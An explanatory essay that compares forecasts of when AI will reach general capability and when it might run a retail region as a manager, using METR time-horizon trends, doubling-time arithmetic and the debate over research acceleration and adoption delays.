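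In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave October 2032 as the date of the first general AI system. The question requires one system to hold a two-hour conversation in which expert judges can't tell it from a person, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions across many subjects and solve programming problems. None of these tests involves management, so a system could pass all four and still bankrupt NovaMind. A system that manages well could also fail to qualify because it can't assemble the model car.

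| Forecast | Middle date | What has to exist | Condition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | Panel survey, spring 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | The same | The same | The same |
| AI Impacts, tasks | 2047 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Feasibility, not adoption | Survey of researchers, 2023 |
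| AI Impacts, occupations | 2116 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Feasibility, not adoption | The same |
| Metaculus | 2032 | One system that passes four tests | Public announcement | Crowd forecast, July 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | About 2031 | AI that does all of an AI company's programming | The model's default settings | Model of trends, end of 2025 |

Cotra forecast AI that transforms the economy by 2050, later revised to 2040, so her forecast also uses a broad definition. The ten-year claim that accompanied the Kunshan recruitment study has no stated definition.

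### An automated coder and an automated manager

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system able to do all of the programming at a company that develops advanced AI. The group released its model at the end of 2025, and readers noted that the new date of about 2031 was some years later than in *AI 2027*, its best-known scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo replied for the group that the scenario had always been earlier than its authors' medians. His was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

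One of the forecasters described "a clash between what the model says and my more intuitive sense" and mostly went with the model. A reader complained that this gave others little reason for confidence, and asked for smaller predictions that could be proved wrong sooner, each from a named forecaster. Such predictions would help a great deal with managerial work, for which nobody has published a series of intermediate milestones comparable to METR's tasks.

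An automated coder does not have to appoint people, bargain with suppliers or wait for customers, but it might need some of a manager's skill. According to a summary by a reader of the group's blog, Cotra said that if agents master small tasks, AI managers could in principle delegate work to AI line workers to complete massive projects. She doubted that this would fully succeed, because breaking up a complex project is itself a large task and an understanding of the whole is hard to write down. She also thought it might work surprisingly well, because AI systems produce documentation patiently and cheaply. If she is right about the difficulty, a company could not automate all its programming until AI could also manage other AI. An automated coder would then be good evidence that AI can manage software agents, but not that it can manage people.

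### How the time horizon will grow

METR notes that changing one parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and there is little data to set it.

The arithmetic is easier to see in a simplified version that uses calendar time. Suppose the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then:

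**time for n doublings = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)**

When r equals 1, this reduces to n × D, the ordinary exponential trend. Lifland estimated that an automated coder needs a time horizon of about 125 work years. Reaching that from 16 hours in May 2026 takes almost 14 doublings.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling takes 4 months | First doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
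| 10% shorter | November 2028 | October 2030 |
| The same | December 2030 | June 2034 |
| 10% longer | July 2035 | July 2042 |

Two forecasters could accept every METR measurement and still arrive at very different entries in this table, because METR's estimates for individual models are far too uncertain to show a 10 percent change from one doubling to the next.

Kokotajlo's reason for expecting shorter doublings comes from comparing what people and AI systems gain from extra time. Say that a person's performance on a project starts at h₀ and rises by h for every hour of work, while an AI system's starts at a₀ and rises by a. The AI starts ahead, but the person gains more from each hour. They draw level after:

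**time horizon = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)**

If the AI's head start is 10 and h is 1, the horizon is 20 hours when a is 0.5, 100 hours when a is 0.9 and 1,000 hours when a is 0.99. Once a reaches 1, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite. Steady progress in how well AI uses extra time would therefore lengthen the horizon slowly at first and then explosively.

One reader, a physicist, objected that no finite system has an infinite horizon, and that performance flattens with time for both people and AI. Kokotajlo agreed about the flattening but replied that the toy model gives the same qualitative result with curved lines. The physicist also argued that such long horizons are unnecessary. A software engineer does perhaps ten years of uninterrupted programming in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability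 might be enough. Kokotajlo agreed that this view was reasonable and said the model could represent it.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Lowering the requirement from 125 years to ten removes 3.6 doublings, which moves the date from December 2030 to October 2029 if the doubling time stays at four months. A forecaster who rejects faster-than-exponential growth can still get an early date by setting a lower requirement. Another reader suggested lowering it further because METR's tests use a fairly simple harness (the software around the model), and a better one could divide up a project and catch errors. The group answered that METR had since compared several harnesses, but agreed that the concern was valid.

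For managerial work, the quantity to measure in the toy model is a, which is how much a system improves by spending longer on a job. A regional manager's second year is usually better than the first because the manager has learned from the first. Current models learn little from a job once training ends, apart from the notes they keep. Kokotajlo guessed, with great uncertainty, that researchers would mostly solve such "continual learning" by January 2029 or 2030. Some Anthropic employees had claimed that it would be solved in 2026.

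### Whether progress speeds itself up or runs out of money

The case for early dates rests partly on METR's curve and partly on the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. If AI systems can do much of that research, better systems will arrive sooner, including ones that are good at things nobody has yet trained them to do. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives an example from early 2026. If the fast trend continued through 2027, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months. The post predicts that this would roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies, and that models would reach broadly human-level ability soon afterwards and pass it in 2028 or 2029.

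Doubling the speed of research would halve the time needed to close any gap that more research can close. METR's 40- to 100-fold difference between software and computer use would imply a lag of two years. If management trails software by the same amount, doubling research speed would shorten the lag to one year. But researchers also wait for computers to finish experiments. If waiting takes half their time, even instant thinking would only double the speed of research. An automated research laboratory would help AI managers most if it discovered how to learn from few results, but it would be least useful if the results themselves were missing.

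The same post explains why a forecaster might give early and late dates a high chance and the years between a low one. Companies have made progress largely by buying more chips, but continuing at the same rate after about 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If AI has not reached human level by then, growth in compute slows and the remaining progress has to come from years of gradual efficiency gains. On this view, two forecasters who agree about how AI works could give dates of 2029 and 2045 because they differ slightly on the chance of reaching human level before growth in compute slows.

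The post gives a median of three years for AGI, even though its author expects a slowdown. Two years of the faster trend made horizons about ten times as long as the older trend would have. That lead is equivalent to two extra years of progress, and it remains if growth then returns to its old rate.

Toby Ord sees less reason to expect the lead to grow. He attributes most of the recent gains to models doing more calculation each time they answer. Companies pay for that calculation on every task, so they can't keep multiplying it for long. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His argument is strongest for the newest and most expensive models. Redwood Research's cost figures count against it, because models are still so much cheaper than people that companies could spend much more on them. Companies have less room to increase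 spending on an AI manager whose decisions a director has to check, since the director's time also costs money.

### Whether programming skill carries over

People who give late dates often doubt that success in software is strong evidence about other work. Naam, whose title calls the most important charts in AI "wrong", compares them with real work at OpenAI and Google, and his comparison is still the best evidence for that side. However, it covers research, so it doesn't directly show whether models trained on programming could handle suppliers or staff.

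Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more fundamental objection. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that a system trained mainly to predict text lacks a good internal model of how the world responds to actions, and therefore can't plan reliably. He left Meta to found a company that pursues a different approach, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

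LeCun's objection applies especially to management, because a manager has to predict how customers, staff and competitors will react. The bankruptcies at NovaMind and the models' trouble with football transfer prices partly support it, but Claude Fable 5's results in both simulations suggest that language models can do some planning in an unfamiliar market. If LeCun is right, language models' scores should level off well below those of good human managers, and should fall sharply when researchers change a simulation's rules. His view doesn't by itself imply a late date, since the approach he favours could succeed quickly.

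Kokotajlo and Lifland's side answers all such objections well by arguing that an AI system need not already know how to manage if it can learn quickly on the job. But no such system exists yet, so this is still a prediction. There is little evidence on whether skill at checkable tasks transfers to office work, so forecasters rely on their beliefs about intelligence. Those who think of it as one general ability will expect AI managers soon after AI coders, while those who think of it as many separate skills will expect the timing to differ from job to job.

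### From ability to use

Forecasts also differ because some date when AI could do the work and others date when organisations will use it. AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore adoption and consider only feasibility, while Gartner predicted how many organisations would adopt it. Gartner's track record suggests that adoption is easy to overestimate, though Alibaba's customer service system spread very quickly. The delay between capability and adoption would probably be short for pricing but could last years for appointments.

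The table shows how these disagreements combine for the retail chain. The starting assumptions are that running the region requires a time horizon of one work year at 50 percent success, and that AI's time horizon is 16 hours in May 2026. The first row describes an optimist's view, and each later row changes one assumption while keeping the changes above it.

| Assumption | First year-round use in a region |
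|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months, management level with software, one year to adopt | August 2029 |
| Doubling every 7 months | May 2031 |
| Management a factor of 100 behind software | April 2035 |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | November 2042 |
| Five years to adopt | November 2046 |

The numbers are illustrations, and the share of the delay that each assumption causes depends on the order of the rows. A slowing trend adds more than seven years here because it comes after the gap between management and software, which had already added doublings. Assuming that most of a manager's year consists of short tasks would shorten the required horizon and make all the dates earlier, while requiring 98 percent success would make them later.

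The optimist's and pessimist's forecasts are 17 years apart, although both start from the same measurement and set the same requirements for an AI manager. The optimist expects models to have a time horizon of 2,000 hours on software tasks by August 2028, while the pessimist expects about 180. Testing models on a good enough set of long tasks would show who was right about how fast the time horizon grows. It wouldn't show how far models lag in management compared with software, or how long a chain would take to trust the system. Disagreement on those two points accounts for about eight of the 17 years.
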